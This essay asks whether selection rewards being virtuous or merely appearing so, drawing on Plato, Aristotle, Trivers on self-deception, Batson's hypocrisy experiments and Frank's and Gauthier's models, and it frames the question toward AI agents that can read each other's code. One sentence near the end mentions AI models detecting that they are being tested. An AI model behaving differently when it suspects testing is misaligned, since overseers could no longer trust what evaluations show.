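# Appearing virtuous and being virtuous under selection, and whether AI agents that can inspect each other would change which is rewarded

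## Being virtuous, seeming virtuous, and selection by partners

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people gain more from being virtuous or from appearing virtuous. Evolutionary theorists have taken up the question because people choose friends, mates and allies partly by reputation, which may reward the appearance of virtue whether or not the virtue is real. The question has lately been extended to AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, because they might be able to read each other's code, while people can judge each other only by words and conduct.

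The classic statement of the problem is in the second book of Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Plato's brother Glaucon presents Socrates with an argument that he does not believe but has never heard properly refuted. He begins with the origin of justice, arguing that people gain by doing wrong but lose more by suffering it. Those who cannot wrong others without being wronged themselves therefore agree to do neither, and they call the terms of their agreement justice. It is a compromise between the best position, wronging others with impunity, and the worst, being wronged with no means of revenge. Glaucon adds that anyone strong enough to do wrong without suffering it would be mad to agree to this.

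Glaucon argues that people keep the bargain unwillingly, and he illustrates this with a story. A shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of one Gyges, takes a gold ring from a corpse in a chasm opened by an earthquake. He finds that turning the ring's setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He then joins the messengers who report to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would both do the same if each had such a ring. If someone did hold back, other people would privately think him a fool, but they would praise him in front of each other for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

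After the ring, which lets its wearer act unseen, Glaucon imagines two men whom everyone misjudges. One is perfectly unjust but believed to be just, and can talk or fight his way out if a misdeed comes to light. The other is perfectly just but believed to be unjust. Glaucon denies him a reputation for justice because it would bring him honours and gifts, and then nobody could tell whether he was just for the sake of justice or for the gifts. The just man is whipped, racked, blinded and finally crucified, while the unjust man holds office, marries into any family and does business with anyone he likes.

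Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that even people who praise justice concede Glaucon's point, because they praise it for its rewards. Fathers urge their sons to be just because a good reputation brings offices and alliances. Poets add gifts from the gods, but they also say that sacrifices can persuade the gods to overlook injustice. A clever young man who hears all this will conclude that he should appear virtuous while being cunning. He will admit that keeping up the appearance is hard, but so is anything great, and political clubs and teachers of persuasion can help. Adeimantus complains that nobody has yet explained what justice does inside a person when neither gods nor men can see it.

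Socrates replies that justice benefits the soul of the person who has it. Even if he is right, this does not settle the evolutionary version of the challenge. Glaucon asks him to set aside rewards and consequences, but selection works only through them. Selection here means any process in which types that do better become more common, whether they spread by birth, copying, purchase or training. If an unjust man with a reputation for justice gets the offices, marriages and partners, men like him will become more common, even if injustice makes their souls wretched.

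### Virtue, behaviour and reputation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a disposition that "goes all the way down", shaping what a person notices, feels and chooses, and above all what she accepts as a reason. Someone who deals honestly because honesty is the best policy, or for fear of getting caught, is not acting as an honest person acts. Aristotle made the same distinction in *Book II* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that an act is just if it is the kind of act a just man would do, but that a man acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a stable character. He contrasted this with the arts, where the excellence of a product lies in the product itself.

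Virtue is a morally good disposition, meaning how an agent would act, and for what reasons, across situations, including when nobody is watching. The definition needs both the actions and the reasons. A man who leaves a lost purse alone in an empty street because he suspects a hidden camera is not honest, even though he behaves well unobserved. Neither is a man who has excellent reasons and warm feelings but pockets the purse anyway.

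A person can behave well for years without being virtuous. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers acts just like an honest one until he serves a tourist who will never return and cannot count the coins. This is why the encyclopedia entry warns against crediting someone with a virtue because of one act, or even a run of similar acts, when their reasons are unknown. Reputation is even further removed from virtue than behaviour is, because it depends on what other people happen to see and say, so the neighbours of a woman who secretly gives away half her income may think she is a miser.

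Glaucon's two men are also extreme cases. Virtue comes in degrees, and most people who deserve to be called honest or kind have blind spots, such as coldness towards strangers with certain accents. Selection acts mostly on mixed characters like these.

### Why a trait spread, and what its bearer wants

In what biologists call partner choice, individuals pick whom they deal with. Cooperative individuals can then leave exploiters and team up with each other, while those nobody picks miss the benefits of working together. Reputation lets people also judge potential partners by dealings they weren't part of. *Multiple Reputations* reviews field studies among the Hadza of Tanzania, the Ache of Paraguay and the Quechua of Peru in which people tended to cooperate more with those who had a reputation for being helpful and generous. Competition for partners can also increase generosity as individuals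 try to outdo one another in giving, which is usually called competitive altruism (*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*).

None of this implies that generous people are calculating, because the reason a trait spread can differ from what motivates the people who have it. People like sweet things because a taste for sugar led their ancestors to calories, but someone who reaches for a peach wants the peach. In the same way, a tendency to help may have spread because helpers gained good reputations and good partners, while the people who have it sincerely want others to be well.

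Glaucon conflates how justice arose with why people practise it. He moves from describing its origin as a bargain for mutual advantage to claiming that everyone who practises it does so unwillingly. His evidence for that step is the ring of Gyges, a thought experiment whose outcome he supplies himself.

Sperber and Baumard (2012), in *Moral Reputation*, suggest that being virtuous and seeming virtuous may even fit together: if the function of moral behaviour is to secure a good reputation as a cooperator, the best way to secure it may be to have genuine moral motives and act on them. A person who behaves well only when observed has to judge each time whether anyone is watching, and will sometimes be wrong. But Sperber and Baumard also think that a reputation is too important to leave to the moral sense alone, so a separate concern for how one looks has probably evolved beside it. On this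 view an ordinary person has both motives, and a prospective partner would like to know which is stronger when nobody is watching. The person may not know either, if the biologist Robert Trivers was right that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Theorists usually study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that dates from 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners to make it accessible to psychologists. In the familiar version, each of two suspects can keep silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The payoffs are then as follows, with the player's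 own payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 0. Glaucon's bargain has the same structure. Compared with mutual restraint, a player gains 1 by wronging the other and loses 3 by being wronged, so restraint is worth agreeing to, but each party would break the agreement if he had the ring.

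To see what happens when a whole population plays, theorists use replicator dynamics, a model in which a type's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the rule for one generation:

new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness)

Fitness here is a baseline plus the average payoff from the game. If half the population cooperates and pairs form at random, a cooperator meets another cooperator half the time. Its average payoff is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, so with a baseline of 4 its fitness is 4.5. A defector earns ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, for a fitness of 5.5. Average fitness is 5, so the cooperators' share falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.45 after one step and to about 0.40 after two. It keeps falling towards zero because, with these payoffs, defectors earn 1 more than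 cooperators at every mixture. As defectors spread, the population's average payoff also falls, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8.

Cooperators die out because pairing is random. If they paired only with each other, they would earn 2 and defectors, left to pair among themselves, would earn 0. The cooperators' share would then rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in one generation. Partner choice moves a population part of the way from random pairing towards this complete sorting.

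*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to test how far partner choice can support cooperation without reputation. Players met in pairs for repeated rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and knew nothing of a new partner's past. In one version, pairs stayed together until chance separated them; in the other, either player could leave. Across the range of settings tested, average cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, though the exact figure depends on where the range stops. Being able to leave helped dependable players end up with each other. But it also helped cheats. If everyone cooperates from the first meeting, a newcomer can defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, so no such population is stable. Cooperation lasts only where partners begin by defecting for at least one round and then cooperate with those who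 stay.

The same work shows that selection can act on a disposition only through what agents do in the situations that arise. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates and no one has the option to leave. Some are conditional cooperators, who would stop cooperating with a partner who defected, and others are unconditional cooperators, who would keep cooperating regardless. As long as no defector appears, both kinds behave identically and receive the same payoffs. The conditional cooperators can therefore dwindle by chance, and once they are gone, defectors can invade.

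### Two questions

Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, uses a simple model to argue that reputation widens the gap between conduct and disposition in one respect. Two conditional cooperators are playing the repeated game when one is about to drop out, because of injury or bankruptcy, for example. The other can give up some of its own payoff to improve the partner's chances of staying in. A third party is available as a replacement with probability *f*.

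For example, a partnership that lasts two more rounds on average is worth 4 with the payoffs above. If the partner has a 50% chance of staying without help and a 75% chance with it, secret help is worth 1 − *f* to the helper, before subtracting what the helper gives up to provide it. The value depends on *f* because keeping a partner matters less when another is easy to find. If onlookers treat a refusal to help as a defection, visible help is worth 3 + *f*, because it also preserves the helper's standing with the possible replacement. As *f* rises from 0 to 1, the value of visible help rises from 3 to 4 and the value of secret help falls from 1 to 0.

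The model predicts more help in public only if onlookers hold a refusal against the person who refused, and with these numbers they must do so more than half the time. There is little evidence from real societies so far. Barclay cites a survey in the United States and Japan, which found that people who can change partners easily trust others more in general but are no more intimate with their friends. Still, the model describes a process Adeimantus would recognise, in which the freedom to choose good partners makes people more helpful in public and less helpful in private.

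Whether partners reward an agent's real disposition depends on how well they can detect it, by judging character or, where the agents are programs, by reading the code. Barclay points out that a partner who values someone's welfare is worth more than one who helps for show. People therefore have reason to look for clues to a partner's disposition, such as a kindness discovered by accident. A mimic, an agent that signals a cooperative disposition it doesn't have, has equal reason to fake those clues.

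The second question is whether the rewarded disposition is morally good, and seeing other agents' dispositions perfectly would not settle it. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates remarks that a band of thieves could accomplish nothing if its members wronged one another. A thief who could read minds would pick loyal accomplices, and loyalty would spread among thieves at the expense of people who had no say in the choice. Tucker's prisoners are similar, since they cooperate by keeping silent to the police. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courage is commonly said to let a desperado do far more wicked things than a timid man could. The entry's answer is that full virtue also requires practical wisdom, an understanding of what is truly worthwhile, but accomplices have no need to select for this understanding.

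## Self-deception, and how well people read each other's character

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers considered how people tell a real disposition to cooperate from a fake one. Reciprocal altruism is helping someone at a loss to yourself when they are likely to return the help later. It can spread when the receiver gains more than the giver loses. A hunter with more meat than he can eat loses little by sharing it, but the meat may keep a hungry neighbour alive, and next month the neighbour may be the one with meat to share.

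Trivers argued that emotions regulate these exchanges. People grow fond of those who help them, feel grateful for large favours, pity people in need, get angry with cheats and feel guilty when they have cheated. A gross cheat, who gives nothing back, soon loses his partners, but a partner may take years to notice a subtle cheat, who gives back slightly less than he received.

Once such emotions govern who helps whom, people can profit by faking them. Fake generosity can win real friendship and favours. Someone who fakes guilt can convince a friend he cheated that he has reformed, then cheat again, and someone who fakes anger over a wrong that never happened may get compensation. Trivers noted that people may fake these emotions without knowing it. If indignation brings compensation, selection may favour people who sincerely feel indignant when nobody has wronged them.

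Selection should also favour people who can detect the fakes, and Trivers expected them to distrust help that comes without real feeling. Suppose a man cheats his business partner, then repays the money because he calculates that the partnership is worth more to him. The partner has his money back, but the same calculation will lead the man to cheat again if nobody is likely to find out, or if the partner is dying. A man who repays the money because he feels guilty is safer to trust. On this argument, people have a selfish reason to care, as Aristotle did, about why someone acts.

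In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Trivers argued that if animals often communicate in order to deceive, selection will favour those that spot deception. That should in turn favour deceivers who are unaware of some facts and of some of their own motives, because they cannot give them away by "the subtle signs of self-knowledge". The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the argument admiringly (Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*). Sharp judges therefore reward both people who have the disposition they appear to have and people who wrongly believe that they have it.

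Trivers proposed in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000) that a self-deceiver stores both true and false information, with the true version in the unconscious mind and the false one in the conscious mind, which other people see first. He expected this arrangement wherever people have something to hide or exaggerate, including their accounts of who owes what to whom. For example, a husband and wife may each believe that they are the long-suffering altruist and that the other is hopelessly selfish.

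He also used himself as an example. For at least forty years he had pocketed other people's pens, matches and chalk without noticing, so he could be honestly surprised if anyone challenged him. He learned of the habit mainly because his pockets filled up. He once took a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them. The habit also worked against him, because he pocketed his own chalk in the middle of lectures.

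### What a self-deceiver might gain

The fullest version of the theory is in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011). A man selling a used car with a failing gearbox illustrates its main claims. Suppose he has carefully avoided having the car checked and has come to believe that it is sound. He has no nervousness for a watchful buyer to notice. He also has less to think about, because he does not have to keep a false story consistent while holding back the true one. If the gearbox fails a week later, the buyer will be less angry with him than with a seller who knew. Von Hippel and Trivers also argue that self-deception has a more general benefit, because people who think too well of themselves show more confidence than the facts warrant, and others respond to confidence.

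The evidence for these advantages is uneven. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, liars give themselves away mainly through mental effort. People who lie without rehearsal blink and gesture less, pause longer and speak in a higher voice. But *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) pooled studies of 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had little or no connection with it. If conscious liars give away so little, people have less to gain from deceiving themselves. The claim about milder punishment does not depend on these signs, since it concerns what happens after the facts come out.

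The theory also has to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided in ways psychologists already recognise, for example between conscious and unconscious memories, and between automatic and controlled processes. An experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, which Trivers describes, comes close to showing the division directly. People listened to recorded voices and said which were their own while an instrument measured their skin's electrical response, which jumps when people hear themselves. Some denied their own voice and others claimed a stranger's, but the skin response was usually right. People whom the experimenters made feel bad about themselves began to deny their own voices, and those made to feel better began to claim other people's.

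### Moral hypocrisy in the laboratory

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent years testing whether people want to be fair or only to look fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reported three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant, who did not exist. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. In the first study the experimenters did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 women took the better task. Only one of the 20 said afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do.

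In the second study the experimenters suggested that flipping a coin would be fair, and supplied one. Ten of the 20 women flipped it in private. Nine of them took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. If all ten flippers had obeyed a fair coin, at least nine would have won the better task only about once in 93 trials. About five should have won, so roughly four of the five losers must have ignored the result, flipped again or decided afterwards what heads had meant.

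In a follow-up paper, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and four colleagues removed the last of these excuses by labelling the coin so that nobody could misread it. The results still favoured the people flipping it. The researchers then had people decide in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, and those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task exactly half the time. They rated the morality of their actions at 8.8 out of 9 on average. The researchers concluded that hypocrites had mainly been avoiding comparing their conduct with their standards. But in a third study, when nothing had reminded people of moral standards before they chose, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally.

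Participants who flipped the coin and took the better task also rated themselves as more moral than those who took it without flipping. In *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen later tested whether this was because some of them had won the flip fairly, and found no support for that explanation. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson concluded that these experiments had found little evidence of moral integrity, and that hypocrites fully succeed only by deceiving themselves.

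These studies show the behaviour more clearly than the self-deception. The groups were small, the prize was trivial, and a student who knew she had cheated could still rate herself highly on a questionnaire. Chance and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, found better evidence that people who cheat can deceive themselves. Some people took a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. They scored higher, then predicted that they would also do well on a longer test without answers, even when an accurate prediction would earn them money.

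People can also avoid learning an uncomfortable fact. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let one student choose between $6 for herself with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the student still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but did not know which option was better for the stranger. The $6 option was equally likely to be worse or better for him, and she could find out which by clicking a button, for free. About 44% did not click. When the $6 option was worse for the stranger, only 38% chose the equal split.

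*Ignorance by choice* (Vu et al., 2023) later confirmed this pattern by combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in similar experiments. Forty per cent of participants avoided information that was easy to get, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. A student who doesn't press the button can truthfully say she did not know she was hurting anyone, but her choice not to find out shows her disposition.

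### Pictures of eyes

If people care a lot about looking moral, even a faint hint that someone is watching might change how they act. For *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) hung a picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room, alternating weekly between eyes and flowers for ten weeks. In the weeks with eyes, people paid nearly three times as much for the milk they used.

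Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support only part of this. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) reports two that found no overall effect on giving. But *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments on behavior such as littering and theft, and found 35% less of it near pictures of eyes. Being seen by real people does seem to increase generosity, but *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) found that the increase was small on average. Most people, then, behave much the same with an audience as without one, at least when the stakes are as small as they are in laboratories. This is in some tension with Batson's results, but Batson's students could cheat and still feel fair, and people who are protecting their opinion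 of themselves have that motive even when nobody else is watching.

### Whether self-deceivers persuade better

Trivers's theory predicts that people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade, and that doing so makes them more persuasive. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested both predictions in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. They offered 306 people a bonus for writing a convincing piece about a man called Mark, and told some to make him likable and others to make him unlikable. The writers first watched a series of short videos of Mark, which went from good behaviour to bad or from bad to good. They could stop watching whenever they liked.

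Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment in which people paid to write essays making Mark seem likable stopped watching videos of him sooner if the flattering ones came first. They then thought more highly of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. This fits the theory, but any self-deception was about a stranger rather than the writers' own merits. They may also simply have been ill-informed, since they never saw the later videos.

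Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory more directly in two experiments published in 2019. In the main one, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 later by convincing "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. Next, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The average estimate was 62.0% among those expecting to persuade someone and 57.8% among the others.

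That difference was barely statistically significant, and leaving out one very pessimistic person in the comparison group makes it non-significant. A second experiment with 400 people gave a clearer result, 60.8% against 54.4%. The pooled estimate is also well past the threshold for significance, so people do seem to raise their opinion of themselves when doing so is useful to them.

To find out whether the higher opinion helped, the experimenters gave each contestant a hint about how well he had done, which was wrong a quarter of the time. Luck therefore made some contestants more confident than others who had performed equally well. Each contestant then sat opposite an employer, who watched his face and body as he stated in one sentence his chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. Part of this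 effect came from the number the contestant stated and part from his manner. The employers were paid for accuracy, but they showed no reliable ability to tell who had done well.

The effect is modest. If the prospect of persuading someone raises confidence by 4 to 6 points, the employer's estimate rises by 1 or 2 points. That might still matter over a lifetime of job interviews and courtships, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. The belief was also about cleverness, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that a flattering belief about one's own honesty works the same way.

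In a third of the sessions, the employers first spent three minutes on a tutorial about signs of lying, such as fidgeting and touching the face. Their estimates then did not respond significantly to a contestant's private confidence, but were about 14 points higher for contestants who were actually in the top two. If this result held up, it would suggest that making judges slightly better can shift the reward from confidence to actual performance. But the random hints in these sessions happened to match true performance almost every time, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of performance. Schwardmann and van der Weele say that the data are difficult to interpret.

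Self-deception may not hide the truth completely. In a study described in PsyPost's *your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception*, Giulia Romano Cappi and Olga Dal Monte of the University of Turin sat 32 volunteers opposite an actor whom they introduced as an expert in lie detection. They found that self-deception has its own slight bodily signs. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the older voice experiment, in which the skin reacted to what the speaker denied. Instruments may be able to detect signs of self-deception that people would miss.

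### How well people spot lies

People are bad at detecting lies without instruments. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies with a total of 24,483 judges, who usually saw equal numbers of lies and true statements from strangers. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people. If half the statements are lies, a statement that such a judge calls a lie has about a 55% chance of being one.

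*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), by the same two authors, found that people differ little in how well they detect lies. Speakers differ far more than judges do, and some look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. How credible a person looked affected the verdict more than anything else, including whether he was lying. An honest man with a shifty manner is in a similar position to Glaucon's just man, who is thought unjust, though the consequences are milder.

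People overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. In *why dont people lie more*, students in San Diego recorded 200 videos in which they either told the truth or lied about a news event, with a financial incentive to be believed in both cases. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51%. The viewers, who earned money for correct guesses, did little better than chance. Fear of being caught may therefore keep people more honest than they would be if they judged the risk accurately.

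These findings are a problem for Trivers's theory. The liars in the studies knew that they were lying, and strangers still could not tell. If conscious lying is this safe, it is hard to see why people would have evolved to lie to themselves. The usual defence is that lying is easier in a laboratory, where the judge is a stranger, little is at stake, and nobody asks awkward questions. A man lying to his wife about money has none of these advantages.

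The way people catch lies in ordinary life suggests another answer. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. Most had learned the truth later, from other people or from evidence such as a receipt. By then it no longer helps to have looked calm, but it does help to have believed the false claim, because people punish a mistake less than a lie. The strongest case for self-deception may therefore be that it reduces punishment, which researchers have tested less than whether it makes people more persuasive.

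### How well people judge character

A partner needs to predict whether someone will cooperate, which is different from judging whether one sentence is true. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested whether people can make this prediction in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. The answer mattered to Robert Frank, an economist, because his theory of moral emotions as commitments works only if others can recognise them. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, and then each played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. They chose in private and also predicted what the others would do.

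About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Players whom others expected to cooperate did so 81% of the time, and players whom others expected to defect defected 57% of the time, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%. These figures imply that players spotted about 40% of the defectors and wrongly suspected about 11% of the cooperators. This is much better than people do at detecting lies, though most defectors still went undetected.

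It is less clear what the players had detected. Two people who get on well in conversation may both decide to cooperate and correctly predict that the other will, because the conversation was friendly rather than because they have judged each other's character. Predictions by someone outside the conversation would be a stricter test. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can observers predict trustworthiness?*, showed people clips from a television game show that ended in a Prisoner's Dilemma for large sums. On average, these observers rated cooperators only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors. Their success came partly from simple clues, such as whether a player had volunteered a promise.

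Trivers's advice to distrust people who help without feeling was about their reasons for helping, which neither experiment examined. Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand (2016) examined reasons in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. One player decided whether to pay to help someone, and could check the price first or agree without looking. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first, who could keep it all. People who helped without checking the price received more trust than those who checked and then helped, and they deserved it because they returned more of the money.

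So observers can learn something about a person's reasons from how she decides, and what they learn is accurate on average. But the first players were also more likely to help without checking the price when they knew the second player would see whether they had checked. Either some of them deliberately skipped checking to appear uncalculating, or, as Trivers would expect, being observed changed how they felt about the price.

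### Rival explanations of self-deception

Many psychologists think people deceive themselves to protect their self-esteem or keep anxiety down. Others think overestimating their chances helps people by making them try harder. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argued along these lines that self-deception benefits individuals enough that it could have evolved even if it had no effect on how others saw them.

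Pinker, who accepts Trivers's theory, thinks comfort and motivation cannot explain why selection would favour false beliefs. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds, but a timid person acts only if he thinks the chance is above 50%. Selection could make him believe the chance is 70%, or it could make him bold enough to act at 30% while keeping his estimate accurate. Making him bolder is better because people use the same belief for many purposes. Pinker compares the false belief to a thermometer that a man resets to read too high because he dresses too warmly, when he could change his rule about sweaters. On a freezing night the thermometer will read above freezing, and he will leave his plants outside to die.

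Trivers points out that a solitary animal would seem to gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself. He allows that a hopeful outlook may have benefits of its own, but asks whether that is self-deception or just optimism. An audience changes the argument, because other people respond to the belief itself as it shows in someone's face and voice.

The third rival explanation is that flattering beliefs are by-products of ordinary errors, with no motive to deceive anyone. Most people can honestly think they are above-average drivers if careful drivers judge driving by care and drivers with quick reactions judge it by reaction speed. People also remember their own housework better than their partner's because they are always present for their own.

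Von Hippel and Trivers answered their critics in *Reflections on self-deception*, published alongside the original article, and conceded little. The original article had argued against the by-product view using experiments in which people dealt more fairly with unwelcome information after reflecting on something they valued about themselves. Feeling more secure should not reduce a plain error of memory or arithmetic. But a need for comfort would explain the result as well as a need to persuade.

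The Munich experiments separate the explanations better, because participants were randomly chosen to have someone to persuade. Ordinary errors and the wish to feel clever should have affected both groups equally. The second experiment also tested whether the chance of winning €15 made the contestants more optimistic, and whether they wanted to feel less guilty about lying, and found no evidence of either. This is good evidence that persuasion is one cause of self-flattery, but it does not show that persuasion is the main cause or the reason self-deception evolved.

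Researchers also disagree about what counts as self-deception. Pinker uses the word only when a mind holds both an accurate and an inaccurate version of the facts, and the part that knows the truth controls what the other part learns. Most of the experiments do not meet this standard. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that the mind need not hold both versions. People can deceive others by steering them away from the facts, and they can deceive themselves in the same way, by not looking where they suspect the facts are. The student who leaves the button alone and the seller who avoids the mechanic both fit this description.

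### The sincere self-deceiver

This dispute about definitions matters to anyone trying to judge character. Imagine a manager who believes she is fair. In meetings she is careful to give colleagues credit, and she helps people without asking what she might lose by it. Once a year she writes a confidential report on her team that nobody else involved will read. As she writes, she recalls her own contributions more easily than other people's, and she takes credit for their work. If someone asks whether she treats her staff fairly, she sincerely answers yes.

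She will pass any test that compares what a person says with what she believes, because the two match. A lie detector measures the strain of hiding something, and she is not aware of hiding anything. In the experiment on helping, she would earn trust by agreeing to help without checking the price. Yet she isn't fair, because fairness depends on how she acts when she could safely be unfair, and she is wrong about how she acts then.

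Whether a closer look inside her head would expose her depends on how self-deception works. If she is as Trivers describes, the truth is stored outside her awareness, and a good enough instrument could find it, just as skin responses registered the voices that people denied were their own. If she only has a habit of not looking, there may be no hidden record to find. An examiner would then have to predict how the habit would make her behave in situations she is not in. Watching her helps only if she does not know she is being watched, and the same difficulty arises when AI models detect signs that they are being tested. Making her look at herself is not reliable either, since Batson's mirror made some people fairer but led others to relax their standards.

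Partners who get better at detecting lies may even help the manager. Suppose they become perfect at it, so that conscious mimics disappear. With the payoffs used earlier, two people who cooperate get 2 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Among reliably fair people, the manager earns the same as everyone else in most of her dealings and 1 more in each one where she cheats, so her type would spread if nobody ever found out.

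However, she will sometimes misjudge what is safe, even though she never consciously considers it. Suppose she is found out in a fraction *e* of the cases in which she cheats, and each time loses partners worth *L* to her. Her average gain from cheating is then 1 − *eL*, which is positive only if *e* is less than 1 ÷ *L*. If the lost partners are worth 20, she gains only if she is found out less than once in 20 times. If people forgive her half the time because she plainly meant well, her average loss when found out falls to 10, and the limit rises to once in ten. A conscious cheat whom nobody forgives would lose on average if found out that often.

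## When a real disposition to cooperate pays better than a feigned one

In the cases discussed so far, cheats lost partners only after someone found them out. In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier each considered what happens when people can partly tell a partner's disposition before dealing with him. Both concluded that someone really disposed to cooperate can then do better than someone who pretends to be, even in dealings where cheating would go unpunished.

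### Frank's blushers

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, began with situations in which people would gain by binding themselves to do something they will later want to avoid. Suppose a merchant needs an agent to sell her goods in a distant port, where she can't check his accounts. An agent who cares only about money will skim the takings. If she knows this, she won't hire him, and he loses a job that would have paid him well even without skimming. An agent who would feel too guilty to skim gets the job, provided she can tell that he would. Frank's example of a telltale sign is blushing. It embarrasses a liar at the time, but people who need someone to trust will prefer a known blusher.

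Frank used a numerical example to show how this affects a whole population. Two cooperators who meet earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 6. A cooperator can give up 1 to check prospective partners and be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't check, she meets a cooperator with probability *h*, the cooperators' share of the population, and earns 4*h* on average. She therefore does better by checking only when 4*h* is less than 3, that is, when cooperators make up less than 75% of the population.

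When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check potential partners, pair off with each other and earn 3. Defectors can pair only with each other and earn 2, so cooperators spread. Above 75%, cooperators stop checking and earn an average of 4*h*, where *h* is their share of the population. Defectors then earn 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which is always 2 more. Under the replicator rule with a baseline of 4, cooperators who start at 60% of the population reach 76% after five generations and then fall back to 72%. Their share then keeps moving between about 70% and 78%.

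Defectors survive in this model because cooperators stop checking for them once they are rare. If a check lowers a cooperator's payoff by *c*, cooperators stop checking when they make up 1 − *c*/4 of the population, so the share of defectors hovers around *c*/4. That share is a quarter when *c* is 1 and one in twenty when *c* is 0.2, so a smaller *c* reduces the number of defectors without eliminating them. If *c* is more than 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors, and cooperation dies out.

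This example assumes that checks are always accurate. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, note that Frank assumed cooperators have the information they need to find each other, without explaining where it comes from. If defectors learned to blush on cue, checking would be useless, and defectors would earn 2 more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two in the population.

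### Gauthier's translucent people

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier considers which disposition a self-interested person would choose to have. A "straightforward maximizer" does whatever best serves his own preferences on each occasion. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and otherwise serves her own preferences. If everyone could see each other's dispositions, only constrained maximizers would get the benefits of cooperation, but if dispositions were hidden, straightforward maximizers would exploit them. Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

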